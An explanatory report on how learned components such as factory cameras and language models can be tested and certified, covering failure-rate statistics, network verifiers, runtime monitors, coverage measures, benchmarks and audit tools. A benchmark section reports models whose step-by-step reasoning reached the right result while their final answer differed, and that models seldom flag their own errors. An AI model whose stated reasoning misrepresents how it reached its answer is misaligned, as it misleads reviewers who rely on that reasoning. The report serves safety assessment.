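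Simulation makes it practical to run far more trials. About 34,000 simulators, each running ten times faster than real time, would cover 3 billion hours in a year. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They added that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment works properly and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. For a camera, the simulator must also generate the scene. If simulated workers are easier to spot than real ones, 3 billion simulated hours will give a very precise failure rate for simulated scenes, but the rate for real scenes will be higher. Theory can't close this validity gap.

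Systems that rarely have to act are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing against even a limit of one failure in a billion missions takes only about 16 months. This might apply to an emergency shutdown system that acts only when something else goes wrong, but not to a flight control system that handles ten or more inputs a second.

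The most promising response is to require less of the learned component. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The pilots are also looking out of the window, so a failed warning counts as minor, with a limit of one per 1,000 flight hours. After allowing for other causes of failure and the number of signs on an average flight, Pai sets the sign detector a limit of 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations. The detector examines 12 pictures as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six.

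If the pictures are independent, a detector could miss the sign in one picture out of ten and the system would still comfortably meet its demanding limit. Such a detector would miss the sign in seven or more of 12 pictures only about 5 times in 100,000. Pai estimates that a test on some 26,400 independent pictures would measure the detector's error rate closely enough.

Pai concedes that successive pictures are not independent, and allows developers to use the calculation to set the requirement but not to verify it. This restriction is essential because glare that hides the sign in one picture will probably hide it in the next. In the worst case, a detector that misses one picture in ten also misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Testing whole approaches is safer. By the formula above, about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign would support the limit at 95%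 confidence. That is a large number, but an airline could manage it.

### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification uses proof instead of testing a sample of inputs. An engineer states a property, such as "the network never advises a left turn", and a region of inputs, such as every encounter in which another aircraft is close on the left. A program then tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region or to find an input that violates it. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no number of tests could do.

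Most of this work concerns ReLU networks, in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. One way to check a network is to calculate bounds on its units' values. The program takes a whole region of inputs and works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit can reach. If even the worst possible output satisfies the property, the proof is complete.

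Bounds can be too loose. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, two units both pass on x, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always zero, but a program that stores only the range of each unit computes an output range of −1 to 1. More precise programs, such as DeepPoly, track how the units depend on the input and get this example right. They still lose precision at units that might be on for some inputs in the region and off for others.

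If the bounds don't settle the question, a program can search case by case. It splits the problem into one case where an uncertain unit is on and one where it is off, then splits each case again on the next uncertain unit. Once every unit is fixed, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 uncertain units have about 2 × 10^90 combinations, so the search is practical only if the program can rule out huge numbers of them at once.

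In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm a violation once somebody has found it, but nobody knows a method that quickly determines whether one exists in every network. Such a method would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. The result concerns the worst case, so a particular network may be easy to check. It also doesn't establish how fast the work must grow as networks get larger. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation needed by Reluplex, an early search program, as exponential in the size of the network, but that description applies only to Reluplex.

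Levy and Perl point out that search programs of this kind also need the network's architecture and parameters. A company that bought its model may not have access to either.

A proof's omissions matter more than the effort it takes. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. A proof about the robot's network would leave out a dirty lens, a worn brake, and any difference between ideal arithmetic and the computer's rounded arithmetic. Proofs can also contain mistakes, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

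Engineers can't write down the property that matters for a camera, because nobody can define a person in pixels. They usually settle for a property they can define, for example that the answer for one given picture stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Proving this doesn't show that the answer is right, or that the same property holds for any other picture.

### Adding a monitor

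Designers can also leave the learned component as it is and put a runtime monitor beside it. If the component makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one error in 1,000, a dangerous error gets through once in 10 million hours:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

Testing the component and the monitor separately saves time only if the tester can get errors without waiting for the component to make them. The component needs about 30,000 hours without a failure, and the monitor has to catch about 3,000 errors in a row, whereas the combined system would need 30 million hours. But a component that errs once in 10,000 hours takes 30 million hours to produce 3,000 errors. One way to get them sooner is to deliberately feed wrong outputs to the monitor. These have to resemble the errors that the component would really make, and nobody has seen many of those.

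The multiplication also has to use the rate at which the monitor misses the component's actual errors, which may be harder to catch than the errors in a test. Littlewood and Strigini explained that separately written programs fail together because some inputs are more difficult than others. One program's failure is a sign that the input is difficult, which makes the other program more likely to fail on it too. Suppose that a tenth of the robot camera's errors happen in low sun, and that the monitor uses a similar camera and misses one in ten of those. That alone brings its miss rate to 1 in 100, and dangerous errors get through once in a million hours instead of once in 10 million. In the extreme case, the monitor misses every error the component makes and adds no protection.

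A monitor that uses a different kind of sensor, such as a laser scanner beside a camera, should share fewer of the component's difficulties, but engineers have to measure how many fewer. If a monitor is simple enough that it may contain no faults, an engineer can argue directly that it has none. A faultless monitor catches every error it was designed to catch, however difficult the input was for the network. Littlewood and Strigini mention pairing a complex channel (here, the network) with a possibly perfect one (the monitor) as a case where evidence of perfection has a definite advantage. The monitor can be conventional software, for which certification procedures already exist.

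All of this assumes that the monitor has a safe action to take. A robot arm can stop, but an aircraft about to land can only climb away and try again, and it needs a working system to do so.

### Statistical certificates and safety nets

Two proposals from 2026 claim to get past these limits, one by better statistics and the other by design.

Levy and Perl would base a certificate on RoMA and gRoMA, the procedures described earlier that disturb pictures at random. For each disturbed version of a picture, RoMA records the network's confidence in its strongest wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be mathematically transformed to do so, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often such a score would exceed a set threshold. gRoMA averages the results over many pictures, then adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample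 average is likely to differ from the true average.

The weak point is the use of a normal curve in place of an enormous number of trials. On such a curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations from the average, but a few thousand disturbed pictures will seldom reach beyond four. A statistical test can confirm that the curve fits where there are data, but there are none at six standard deviations. Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of the exact answer on small networks, which is encouraging for modest targets but very little evidence for a target of one in a billion. They acknowledge that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that an unsafe system could be certified as a result. When the scores aren't normal, as often happens when they put typing errors into a language model's input, one of their remedies is to redefine the disturbances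 until the scores fit, which leaves the original disturbances uncertified.

Levy and Perl say that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how large a sample a limit of one in a billion requires at 99% confidence, but they don't give the number. It is more than 2 × 10^18 pictures, so a test at a million pictures a second would last over 70,000 years. A limit ten times stricter needs 100 times as many pictures, so a limit of one in 1,000 needs only about 2.3 million.

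The proposal also takes a limit per hour from aviation and compares it with a probability per picture. The two must first be converted to the same unit, as Butler and Finelli did in 1993. For a system with ten inputs a second, a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions allows about three failures in 10^15 inputs. The proposal could still be useful for limits of one in 1,000 or so, and for the narrow question of how well a network handles noise. Its braking example is an illustration with no measured result, and the method as described couldn't deliver the certificate in that example.

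Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center avoid estimation altogether. They study an aircraft collision avoidance system whose designers have already computed the best advice for every situation on a fine grid. The resulting table needs at least 4 gigabytes, too much for current aircraft computers, so engineers train neural networks to reproduce it in less space. Because the networks make some mistakes, the team runs them on every grid point, 53,792 for each of the 40 networks that give horizontal advice, and stores the right answer wherever a network is wrong. In flight, the system first checks this small table of corrections, called the safety net, and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

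The networks for horizontal advice were right on 99.65% of the grid points, and those for vertical advice on 97.77%. With the corrections added, both systems are right on every grid point and take up about 5 and 223 megabytes, respectively. Even a bad network would be just as correct with a longer list of corrections.

The guarantee is genuine, but it depends on conditions that few learned components meet:

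- Somebody must already know the right answer for every input. No such table exists for pictures. Even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 dots has 2^10,000 possible versions.
- The guarantee covers the grid points. The system rounds a real encounter to the nearest one, whereas the original design blends the advice from neighbouring points. An earlier safety net used DeepPoly and two search programs to check whole regions between the points, but only for a reduced part of the problem.
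- The original table has to be right, because the safety net will reproduce its mistakes faithfully.
- The tested systems are simplified. In the horizontal one, for example, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full version would have about 10,000 times as many grid points per network.

Under these conditions, the safety net can show more than a sample can, because the team has checked every case. It suits control tables and other functions with few inputs and known answers. It doesn't help the robot company, because nobody can list all the ways a person might look.

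### Where the limits fall

Stricter targets require so much more testing that a method can be practical for one product and unworkable for another.

| Claimed limit on failures | Hours without a failure, at 95% confidence | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
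| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Realistic testing cannot show the rate in the last row before a product goes into service, even with more test equipment. Anyone who insists on showing such a rate by testing alone faces an existence gap, which will probably remain. The robot company, in the second row, would need to run 1,000 cameras in working factories for four months, with conventional scanners in control, and the factories would have to differ enough to count as separate evidence. The company's obstacle is access, although the trial would also be expensive.

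Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that what an engineer can show depends on the particular system, the evidence available and the money for testing. They objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit. Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such measurement, so a company that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

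Conventional flight software has never passed the test in the last row either. Pai explains that aviation's software guidelines are deliberately based on rigorous development instead of failure probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini criticized this as requiring a very low failure rate and then accepting other, insufficient evidence because nobody can prove the rate. An authority that certifies conventional software on those terms can't consistently reject a learned component just because its developer hasn't measured a failure rate of one in a billion. It can reject the component for lacking the other evidence, such as tracing to requirements.

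## Experiments on whether the test methods work

Besides running enough trials, a tester needs a test that finds the faults it is meant to find. Researchers can check whether a method does this by trying it on systems with known or planted faults, then counting how many it finds and how often it raises a false alarm.

### Neuron coverage

Since code coverage reveals so little about a neural network, Pei and colleagues, in *DeepXplore* (2017), proposed counting neurons, the network's small computing units, instead of lines of code. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

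neuron coverage = number of covered neurons / total number of neurons

*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage. Part of its appeal was that testers can't reach 100% straight away. A standard set of 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that some of the networks' behaviour was still untested. Other researchers added stricter versions. One splits the range of each neuron's output into sections and requires tests that reach every section. Another is modelled on modified condition/decision coverage.

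The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weaker than it looks, because no requirement specifies what a particular neuron should do. A tester who finds a neuron the tests don't cover therefore doesn't know whether the missing test matters.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, checked whether test sets with higher coverage find more defects. They modified programs that create adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong, to favour inputs that raise coverage. The new test sets exposed fewer defects, the opposite of what would be expected if coverage were a good guide. The new inputs also looked less natural, and the networks' answers to them were biased towards particular classes.

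Earlier studies had nevertheless found many faults using high-coverage tests. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers a likely reason: those studies were searching for adversarial examples, which turn up almost everywhere, so they would have found faults whatever the coverage. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) adds that a measure can respond to adversarial inputs without helping to find faults on natural inputs, which are most of what a factory camera sees.

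*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier comparison and confirmed that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient-based ones, which calculate the small change to an input that would most increase the network's error. But retraining a network with the gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven methods had found. The two approaches seem to find different weaknesses, which is a modest reason to use both.

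NLC, one of the most advanced newer measures, has no threshold and instead measures how much the neurons' outputs vary, separately and together, across the test set. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. NLC's inventors therefore ignored any test that would lower the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same pictures 20 times and got scores that differed by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

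Kim and colleagues also planted faults in 101 copies of an image classifier. The standard test pictures exposed 44 of the faulty copies. A set of slightly altered pictures, which NLC's inventors had assumed to be worse at revealing faults, exposed 46.

In the newest experiment, *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on five language models that use the transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise, so the measures responded mainly to novelty. They were better at measuring variety. Coverage rose with the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 set-ups, and with the balance between categories in 30 of 33. Guiding a test generator by coverage produced less than 5% more adversarial examples. The models included BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current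 standards, and computing coverage takes more computation for larger models.

A company can therefore use neuron coverage as a rough check that its test set is varied, or as one of several ways to generate tests, but it shouldn't offer the percentage to an assessor as evidence that it has tested enough. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a coverage figure would show that the robot camera's test pictures lack kneeling workers.

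### Neural-network verifiers

Verifiers, the programs that carry out formal verification, have done better. The annual competition VNN-COMP runs them on the same problems, using rented computers of equal cost. It grew from eight teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to eleven teams and 30 sets in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

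Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The tool has to prove the property or produce a counterexample. It scores nothing for giving up, and it loses 15 times as many points for a wrong answer as it gains for a right one.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. That percentage somewhat overstates what verifiers can do, because almost a third of the problems involve tiny networks with about 4,000 parameters. A selection of α,β-CROWN's other results gives a better idea.

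| Task of the network | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 6 minutes on average | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Small pictures, vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 45 | 0 | 36 |
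| Small pictures in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The collision avoidance networks have only five inputs. When researchers first verified them, some problems took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within about two minutes each. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment supplier, contributed the networks that estimate how long a part will last, and seven tools solved all 62 of those problems. Engineers can therefore use verifiers to produce evidence for small control and estimation networks, as long as they can write the requirement as limits on inputs and outputs.

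The changes a proof covers matter as much as the size of the network. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16, a full-sized image classifier and the largest network, but some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. On a set of indoor pictures meant for robotics, it proved 93 of 100 networks stable, but only against tiny camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. Vibration could easily move a factory camera further than that.

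For other perception tasks, the competition uses much simpler networks than industry does. The object detection problems use a version of YOLOv2, a well-known detector, with a much smaller core and pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. The original normally took pictures of 416 by 416 pixels, 64 times as many. The vision transformer problems also use networks with a reduced number of layers, and these networks classify only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly.

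Training a network to be easier to verify usually makes it less accurate. One of the networks in the competition recognises objects in small photographs, and its developer trained it to tolerate changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255 in every pixel. It classified 57% of the unaltered photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 35% would still be classified correctly after any such change. A similar network with a tolerance of 2 steps reached 84% and 66%, which is still too low to be much use for detecting people near a robot.

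Language models are even further from what verifiers can handle. Almost a third of the main track consists of tiny networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network that takes those numbers as input. A proof therefore doesn't cover sentences whose numbers fall outside the tested region, even if they mean almost the same as sentences inside it.

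#### Can an assessor trust the verifier?

The fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 results that the organisers counted as wrong, nnenum gave 58, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months.

These counts can miss errors. When tools disagree, the organisers reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. For example, the tool ACT claimed to prove all 200 vision transformer problems, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have found a better method, but the set's designers had removed nearly every picture for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT also received penalties on 7 of 72 problems in another set.

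Rounding is another source of doubt, because a property proved in exact arithmetic can fail by a small margin when the network runs. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output proofs that others can check. An assessor could then rely on a simple proof checker instead of a large verifier, which would make tool qualification easier.

Good results also take expertise. One entrant submitted a basic tool, SuperSimple, to see how far a non-expert could get with simple techniques, and it solved 46% of the main track. A company without specialists could therefore face an access gap even where the best tool would solve its problem.

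### Monitors and detectors of unfamiliar inputs

When nobody can prove that a network's outputs are correct, a runtime monitor might still detect inputs that the network can't handle reliably. Many monitors raise an alarm when a picture looks unlike the training data. The detection rate is the share of unfamiliar pictures that a monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary pictures that it flags by mistake. A tester can improve either rate by moving the alarm threshold, but this usually worsens the other, so neither rate means much alone.

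Liang, Li and Srikant (2018), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested ODIN, a detector for unfamiliar pictures, on a network trained on small photographs of objects. They set the threshold so that 5% of familiar pictures caused a false alarm. A simple detector based on the network's own confidence missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar pictures, which came from another photograph collection, while ODIN missed 4.3%.

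Even 4.3% is high for a safety function, and the false alarms may be a bigger problem. A camera that takes one picture a second would raise 180 false alarms an hour. Many would come in bursts, but a factory that tolerated a fence would be unlikely to accept a robot that kept stopping for no reason.

The more serious problem is that developers often tune a detector on the same kind of unfamiliar picture that they later use to test it. In a factory, nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar thing will be. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) therefore trained the network on one collection of pictures, tuned the detector on a second, and tested it on a third. Existing detectors had low accuracy on realistic images, and the researchers judged them unreliable in practice.

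Some detectors unexpectedly rate unfamiliar inputs as more probable than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained models to estimate how probable a picture is. Models trained only on pictures of animals and vehicles rated photographs of house numbers as more probable than the pictures of animals and vehicles. A monitor built on those estimates would have let the house numbers through.

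These experiments are several years old, and newer detectors may well do better, but the three-collection design is still the right way to test them. Until a detector passes such a test on pictures from its intended workplace, a company can use it to collect unusual cases for review but shouldn't rely on it to reduce the rate of dangerous failures. A conventional laser scanner is a safer choice for that purpose.

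### Explanations

Explanation methods try to show why a model gave an answer, usually by highlighting the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer. An assessor might hope to use them to check a model the way reviewers check code. For example, if the highlighted area is a worker's orange vest and not the worker, the model has learned the wrong thing.

A highlighted image is evidence of how a model works only if the highlighting depends on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the highlighting before and after. With some methods, the highlighting barely changed, even though the randomization had erased what the network learned in training. Those methods mostly traced edges in the image. With others, including the widely used Grad-CAM, the highlighting did change,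 so they passed this minimum test.

Passing a test doesn't make an explanation method useful to a reviewer. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on an irrelevant clue and then checked whether explanations revealed it. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't already know what to look for, especially if the clue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some methods also pointed to an irrelevant clue that the model wasn't using.

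An assessor who already suspects that a model relies on vests to detect workers can photograph workers without vests and count how many the model misses. This is a more direct test than any explanation. Explanations can still give developers ideas about what to test next, but they can't show that a model has no hidden faults.

### Benchmarks for general-purpose models

Developers of language models rely mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks to see whether they measure what they are said to measure. They screened 46,114 conference articles from 2018 to 2024 to find the benchmarks, which 29 experts then examined.

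About 78% of the articles defined the ability they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their questions from easily available data. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a difference between models was real or due to chance. About 53% offered some evidence that the benchmark was valid.

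Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on such an exam wouldn't predict how well it handles large numbers.

The review doesn't cover benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, and when two reviewers read the same article, they agreed only moderately. Still, a model owner who presents a benchmark score to an assessor should expect to supply most of the evidence that the score is valid.

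### Right once or right every time

A well-designed benchmark can also report the wrong statistic for certification. Most report how often a model is right on a single try, whereas *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models are right on every try.

Kelly and colleagues' test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and those in a family differ only in details such as names, colours or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. For the consistency score, they calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly in four tries each, or 16 tries in total.

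A single mistake has a large effect on this score. Suppose a model answers three of the four questions in a family correctly on all six tries, and the fourth on five of six. It is right 23 times out of 24, or 96% of the time. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four tries out of six avoid the mistake, so the family scores 33%.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
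| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged only 86% for consistency. Certification needs the consistency figure because an assessor sees a limited number of tests but approves the system for all similar situations. A pass is weak evidence if the model fails the same test the next day, or fails when somebody changes a name in it. A single-try score is still useful for estimating how many errors to expect. At 97.8% accuracy, a hospital that asked a model 100 such questions a day would get about two wrong answers daily.

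The pattern of the failures is more worrying than their number. In most of the families where a leading model failed, it got three of the four questions right on all six tries and made mistakes only on the other one. These results show that it is unsafe to test language models the way ordinary software is often tested, by trying one example from a group of similar inputs and assuming that the others will behave the same way.

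Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer would only partly help. Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. GPT-6.2 Astra's results rarely varied between tries at the same question, so repeating a question would almost never correct it. Asking several models also has limits. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, much as separately written programs tend to fail together on difficult inputs.

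A reviewer also cannot rely on the model to signal its own mistakes. Among wrong answers, 39% of those from Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives, compared with 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A monitor that flagged such answers would miss most errors, and its false-alarm rate is unknown because nobody counted how often the models hedged when they were right. Written reasoning can also mislead. In 42 of the 132 cases in which a model made an error in a simple text procedure, its step-by-step reasoning reached the right result but its final answer was different.

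About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and more computing time for reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its consistency rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. A company that wants to use such a model to inspect parts or watch a work area can't expect more reasoning time to fix the problem.

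These percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. That made the test harder than a random selection of easy questions. Individual human testers correctly answered 90.8% of the final questions they saw, a lower share than the best models managed on a single try. Nobody measured how consistent the human testers were.

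The test is also far too small to certify anything demanding. Even a perfect score on all 136 families would show only that a model fails on fewer than about one family in 45, by the formula for trials without a failure. A model owner could reasonably support a claim of one failure in 100, or perhaps 1,000, by using the same design with more questions drawn from its own work. That rate might be enough if a person checks every answer.

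### From the laboratory to a factory or hospital

Some of these experiments give limited evidence of how networks perform when conditions change. The developers of the traffic sign networks in VNN-COMP also tested them on Belgian and Chinese signs, using only the types of sign that the countries share with Germany. Their most accurate network recognised 96% of German signs, 88% of Belgian signs and 82% of Chinese signs. A verifier's result for a German sign would still have been correct, but it would not have helped predict this drop.

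Researchers also clean up their tests, usually for good reasons. Kelly and colleagues dropped 115 families of questions during quality checks, for problems such as an ambiguous picture or a wrong reference answer. That made the scoring fair, but a hospital has to deal with ambiguous referral letters. The researchers also gave the models no tools or standing instructions, whereas a hospital would probably supply both. The failure rate in a hospital could therefore be higher or lower than in the laboratory, and the laboratory score doesn't show which.

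None of the experiments described here on coverage, verifiers, detectors, explanations and benchmarks compares test results with performance in real use, which the factory trial suggested for the robot camera would do. A group of hospitals could score several diagnostic models with the same test, run the models alongside the usual doctors for some months without acting on the models' output, and see whether the models with better scores made fewer mistakes. If the scores predicted the mistakes in hospitals that had played no part in designing the test, an assessor would have a reason to trust the test for similar hospitals.

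## Counts of available tools and surveys of their users

People who deny that there is a shortage of tools can cite catalogues with hundreds of entries, while those who see a shortage can cite surveys in which companies report a lack of tools, standards or skilled staff. The evidence conflicts less than it seems to, largely because catalogue compilers and survey respondents mean different things by "tool".

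### An inventory of 390 audit tools

In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) investigated which tools exist for auditing AI systems, which ones auditors use, and what auditors still need. They define an audit as an independent evaluation of a deployed system, and a tool as any software, service, framework or other resource that people use in an audit. This definition of a tool covers statements of principles as well as test programs.

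In August 2022 the researchers collected 148 tools from academic audits, news articles, government and law-firm reports, and existing lists, and sorted them into 21 categories. They then searched Google and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for more examples in categories with few tools. They stopped when new finds no longer differed from earlier ones. This search added 181 tools by October 2022, and they added another 61 by September 2023. Finally, they grouped the categories into seven stages of an audit.

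| Stage | Tools | What the tools help an auditor do |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | 43 | Find systems worth auditing and the harm they might do |
| Standards | 184 | Decide which principles and norms to audit against |
| Transparency infrastructure | 12 | Get controlled access to a company's model or data |
| Data collection | 42 | Gather data on a system's behaviour from outside |
| Performance analysis | 116 | Measure or explain what a model does |
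| Audit communication | 2 | Present the results |
| Advocacy | 13 | Campaign for changes afterwards |

The numbers add up to more than 390, probably because some tools serve more than one stage. Elsewhere in the paper, Ojewale and colleagues give slightly higher figures, such as 194 and 126 for the two largest stages, but the pattern is the same.

Almost half of the tools concern standards. They include 75 statements of principles and 41 checklists or other self-assessments. Only 8% of the standards tools contain any code or data, so a company could work through nearly all of them without running its model.

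Of the performance tools, 63 deal with accuracy or safety, 33 with explanations and 27 with fairness. The robot company from the earlier sections would look first at the accuracy and safety tools, about a sixth of the inventory. But some of these are general-purpose, such as programs that compare two versions of a product on live users.

The scarcity of tools for communication and advocacy is probably real, because the researchers searched hardest for the kinds of tools they had found least often. It matters little for certification because a maker of industrial presses, for example, does not need a tool for organising campaigns and already has hazard analysis for discovering harms.

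The search was less suited to finding industrial tools. The researchers used the names of their categories as search terms, alone or with phrases like "audit tool" and "responsible AI". They could easily have missed a neural-network verifier whose makers don't use those terms. They also searched almost entirely in English and stopped more than three years ago. Nobody can infer from the total of 390 how many tools a machine builder could use today.

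### What the auditors lacked

Ojewale and colleagues also held 27 interviews with 35 people who audit AI systems or build auditing tools. Of these people, 22 were in North America and five in Europe. The researchers recruited them through their own networks and by referral. The interviewees worked for large technology companies, start-ups, government agencies, universities, charities, newsrooms, and law or consulting firms. None of these categories covers manufacturers, hospitals or airlines.

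One of the interviewees' most frequent complaints was that data was hard to get. One auditor, from a civil society group, said, "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data". That would take a legal power, which software cannot provide. A journalist similarly thought that an exemption from the US computer-crime law would help more than the access that European rules require platforms to offer researchers.

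Auditors still had difficulties once they had the data. One government auditor attributed 90% of the work to figuring out what the tables and columns contained, which ones to join, and what to measure. The inventory contains no tool for managing or cleaning audit data. This gap would also affect industrial companies, since someone has to check the labels on test pictures, but what is missing is convenient tools and labour more than scientific knowledge.

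Other complaints concerned validity. An auditor at a start-up was "still not convinced of the validity, even, of some of those methods" in popular monitoring tools. A government auditor pointed out that varying a model's inputs can produce combinations that no real user would have. SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs, was the performance tool with the most followers on GitHub. Ojewale and colleagues cite critics who consider its results easy to misuse, and found that performance tools often did not assess whether a model did its basic job.

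Many auditors built their own tools even when others were available. One said existing tools would only complicate the work, and another wanted the influence inside the company that came with controlling the test equipment. So a low rate of use is weak evidence that no suitable tool exists. An earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners, which Ojewale and colleagues cite, found that 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit.

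### How a tool gets into a catalogue

Official catalogues are larger and more current, but a listing doesn't show that a tool works. The best known is the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A program adds some of its entries automatically by collecting AI-related projects from GitHub and keeping those in the top tenth for stars (bookmarks by other users) and forks (copies others have made to work on). ChatGPT then labels each project by purpose, target users and stage of development.

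Filtering by popularity is reasonable for a catalogue of general software, but it works against certification tools, because a program for testing cameras on presses will never have many users, however good it is. The resulting catalogue is broad. Entries from June 2026 include a benchmark from the software company Salesforce for AI agents that handle customer relations, and a scheme for rating the energy use of models.

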